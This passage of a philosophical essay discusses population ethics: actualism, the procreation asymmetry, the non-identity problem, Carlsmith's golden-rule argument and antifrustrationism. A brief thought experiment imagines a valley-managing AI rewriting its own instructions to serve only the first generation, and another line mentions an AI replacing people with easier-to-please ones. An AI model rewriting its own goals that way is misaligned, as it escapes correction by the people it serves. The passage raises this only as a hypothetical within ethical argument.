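Weak actualism implies both halves of the asymmetry. Creating Misery is wrong because she would object, and not creating Joy is permissible because nobody would object. Strong actualism implies only the second half. If we don't create Misery, she is not an actual person, so her interests don't count against creating her. Creating her would then have been permissible, which is hard to believe.

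### Jack or Jane

In *Voices from another world*, Caspar Hare (2007) argues that actualism leads to absurd results. In *What is Moral Actualism?*, Bax (2023) retells Hare's main example. Kate has to create either Jack or Jane, each of whom would be relentlessly miserable and would prefer not to exist. She has no preference between them. If she creates Jack, he is actual and Jane isn't, and it would have been better for Jack if she had created Jane. If she creates Jane, it would have been better for Jane if she had created Jack.

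Strong actualism implies that Kate always ought to do whichever act she doesn't do. Weak actualism implies that both acts are wrong, which violates Brown's condition that some act must always be permissible.

Under actualism, Kate can't argue that creating Jane would have been just as bad, because Jane never exists and so her suffering doesn't count.

In Spencer's unequal version of the choice, we must create either Misery or Moremisery, whose life would be even worse. If we put Misery's life at −5, Moremisery's at −9 and nonexistence at 0, creating Misery is the obvious way to limit the damage. But once Misery exists, what counts under strong actualism is that she has −5 instead of the 0 she would have had if we had created Moremisery. Moremisery's −9 doesn't count. Strong actualism therefore implies that we should have created Moremisery.

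Bax tries to save actualism by counting only the people who exist at the time of the choice. Kate is then free to create either child. But Misery then has no complaint, even when nobody had to create her. Bax suggests that living people can still hold general standards about how to treat future generations. Whether it is wrong to create Misery would then depend on what living people care about, which leaves out the person who suffers.

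Spencer's own proposal, stable actualism, removes a different flaw. He argues that a fact can't make an act permissible if doing the act would make that fact untrue. Misery's absence therefore can't make it permissible to create her, because she would then exist, but Joy's absence can make it permissible not to create her, because she would still be absent. This gives both halves of the asymmetry, but it means that not creating Joy is permissible only if we don't create her. John Broome finds it implausible that what we ought to do could depend on what we do.

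Spencer thinks his view fits how we feel in hindsight. It makes sense to be glad if we create Joy, and neither glad nor sorry if we don't. But Kate can't use his principle to decide what to do, because neither of her options remains best once she has chosen it. Spencer thinks she may face a true dilemma. Such a dilemma is easier to accept when the two lives are equally bad than when one is clearly worse.

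### When everyone is glad

Actualism has the opposite problem when the people an act creates are happy to be alive. *Persons in Prospect* describes a version of Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. If we waste resources now, people in the twenty-second century may have to walk to work and read by candlelight. But if we turned down our heating instead, different couples would conceive children at different times, and the people reading by candlelight would never exist. So we can't save the resources for them.

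In an invented example, waste might lead to a billion people with lives worth 40 units each, and conservation to a different billion with lives worth 70 each. A total utilitarian favours conservation because it produces 70 billion units rather than 40 billion. But each person born after the waste has a life worth living and would not have existed otherwise. If people alive now prefer warm houses and don't care about their descendants, everyone who ever exists is glad of the waste.

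The people reading by candlelight could be glad to exist and still think we shouldn't have wasted the resources. Howard's gambler's child can enjoy the money without thinking the gamble was justified. Both responses are compatible with the endorsement rule because under it people judge the act and not just how their lives went. But if the waste didn't make a person reading by candlelight worse off, she needs another reason to disapprove of it. She might believe that people should make good lives possible for whoever comes next. Her verdict then relies on a principle about what people owe each other, and the endorsement rule works only if enough future people happen to accept that principle.

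Caspar Hare's solution is to compare positions instead of particular people. He says we should sometimes ask how things would have gone for whoever would have been in your place, even if that person never comes to exist. On this view, waste is worse for "the people of the twenty-second century", whoever they turn out to be, just as conceiving now is worse for "Deborah's child".

This works well when the same positions exist either way, but if we don't create Joy, nobody occupies her position. It also fits the endorsement rule awkwardly, because endorsement has to come from the actual people in a position, and they can still say they are glad of what we did.

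### The golden rule and possible people

In 2014 Paul Christiano drew a different lesson from the golden rule, proposing to treat other people's preference for coming into existence as he would treat his own. If he would want someone to create him, he has a reason to create others who would want the same. This led him to put great weight on future generations and on bringing people into existence, although he saw problems with appealing to the preferences of people who don't exist.

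*Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule* (Carlsmith 2021, also published as *Against neutrality about creating happy lives*) argues that we can have a reason to create someone who would be glad to be alive. Carlsmith imagines that Wilbur has a machine that can create Carlsmith and show in advance how his life would go. Using it would take a few unpleasant hours, which Wilbur could otherwise spend on a pleasant walk to a café. Wilbur looks through Carlsmith's friendships, mistakes and disappointments, and gives up his walk to create him. Carlsmith says he would thank Wilbur as he would thank someone who saved his life. He then imagines having the machine himself and being able to create Michael, who would love being alive. In Michael's place, Carlsmith would want to be created, so he concludes that he has a reason to create Michael.

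The usual objection is that existing can't be better for Michael, because if he didn't exist, there would be no Michael for things to be worse for. Carlsmith answers that life could be good for Michael without being better for him than nonexistence, or that it could be better for him. He doesn't claim that he would wrong Michael by going for a walk. *mistakes with nonexistent people* answers such objections by arguing that value depends on how the available choices compare, not on any one of them alone. The empty half of Joy's row then wouldn't show that nothing is lost by not creating her, because her happiness appears in the other half.

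Carlsmith also uses an argument from Broome against being neutral about creating happy people. If creating a moderately happy person and creating a very happy person are each exactly as good as creating nobody, it is hard to see why we should prefer to create the very happy one, as nearly everyone does.

An actualist can reply that someone whose life is worth 40 could complain if we might have given her a life worth 80, but not if the only alternative was not creating her. Creating her at 40 is then permissible when the only alternative is creating nobody, but wrong when we could also create her at 80. Creating nobody is permissible in both cases. Together, these verdicts violate Brown's dominance condition. Chappell (2016) argues in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that the asymmetry only seems intuitive at first, and that we should give it up.

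The golden rule has stranger implications for beings who don't care whether they exist. Suppose Clippy wants paperclips, but building Clippy uses metal. If we could make 1,000 paperclips ourselves, and Clippy could make only 400 from the metal left after building it, Clippy would want us not to build it. Someone who counts possible people's preferences should therefore make the 1,000 paperclips and not build Clippy. If we built Clippy anyway, it would be angry that we had.

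There are also infinitely many other possible beings with preferences about a world that doesn't contain them. For any being who wants more paperclips, there could be another who wants fewer. Carlsmith says that if we add up all their preferences, they might cancel out or give a very strange result.

We could count only the preferences of beings we actually create, but Clippy would still wish we had done something else. This restriction also doesn't guarantee that people will enjoy their lives. niplav imagines parents using genetic editing to have children who intensely want to have been born but aren't especially happy. A preference utilitarian who counts satisfying new preferences as a benefit might have to produce as many of these children as possible.

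### Counting only frustration

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, avoids this by holding that, other things being equal, creating a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as creating no preference. Fehige calls this view antifrustrationism. On this view, we should choose the act a that minimizes F_1(a) + F_2(a) + … + F_n(a), where F_i(a) is the total strength of person i's preferences that a leaves frustrated.

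On this view, creating Joy, who would be perfectly satisfied, makes no difference to the sum. Creating Misery adds her frustrated wishes, so we shouldn't create her. But if we have to create either Misery or Moremisery, who would have more frustrated wishes, we should create Misery. The new satisfactions from Arneson's pill also add nothing.

But under antifrustrationism, any frustration in a new life counts against creating it, and nothing in that life can count in its favour. Carlsmith points out that the view implies an empty world is better than a utopia in which someone gets a single paper cut. Even Joy will presumably stub her toe at some point, so the view also implies that it would be better not to create her.

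Antifrustrationists can say that living people want children and want humanity to continue, and that leaving the world empty would frustrate these wishes. But this reason to create a next generation would disappear if too few people cared about having one, however wonderful the new lives would be.

### Judges who come and go

Consulting only the people alive when we decide, and leaving out possible people, stops a powerful AI from replacing us with people who are easier to please. But it also means that the aim changes whenever someone is born or dies, as Wei Dai points out in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*.

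Imagine an AI that manages a valley for whoever is alive at the time. At first, most people there want a forest, so it plants trees. Sixty years later, many of them have died and most of the people alive want farmland, so it cuts the trees down. The AI could have foreseen this at the start. By the first generation's standards, it would have done best to rewrite its own instructions then, so that it always served the people alive on that first day. The trees would have been safe, but nobody born later would ever have had a say.

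Wei Dai doubts that any utilitarian wants an arbitrary generation to control the whole future. One commenter replies that living people often care about their descendants. The descendants' wishes would then count, but only as much as the living people wanted them to.

Human institutions face a milder version of this problem, and usually let each generation undo what the last one did. This is fairer to people born later but makes long projects harder. A rule that counts only the endorsement of living people doesn't clearly favour this arrangement, since the first generation might well approve of binding its successors.

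niplav adds that even without births and deaths, counting only existing preferences may stop people from growing morally. Someone with a stable preference has a reason to want to keep it, so satisfying everyone's present preferences could mean protecting them from change.

Wei Dai mentions Robin Hanson's suggestion that we should try to consider everyone who has lived, will live or could live. This would keep the aim the same over time, but it would again include Clippy and its infinitely many rivals. Their preferences would also need unequal weights, because giving every possible set of preferences equal weight would make them cancel out.

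### What total utilitarianism does instead

Total utilitarianism avoids most of these problems because it doesn't need anyone to give a verdict. A hedonistic version counts the mouse's pain directly. It favours creating Joy and counts against creating Misery. If we have to create either Misery or Moremisery, it favours creating Misery. It favours conservation whoever the future people turn out to be, and its aim doesn't change when people die.

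It is also very demanding. If Michael's life would contain more happiness than Carlsmith's walk, and nothing else is at stake, Carlsmith acts wrongly by going for the walk. He could use the machine again the next day, and would have to keep giving up his afternoons as long as each new life added more happiness than creating it took away. Many people who are glad to be alive would still not think he owed this to anyone.

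The total can also favour quantity over quality. Ten billion people with lives worth 80 units each have a total of 800 billion, while a trillion people with lives worth 1 unit each have 1,000 billion. By this measure the second population is better, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The endorsement rule can lead to the same conclusion if it adds up the approval of everyone who would exist, since a trillion people might each be very slightly glad to be alive.

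A total utilitarian also has no basic objection to painlessly killing people and replacing them with happier ones. Fear, grief and the risk of mistakes are good reasons against doing this in practice, but they depend on the circumstances. The people who would be killed can object more directly that they want to go on living. A rule based on what they would endorse before the act can forbid the killing for that reason, even if their replacements would be delighted to exist.
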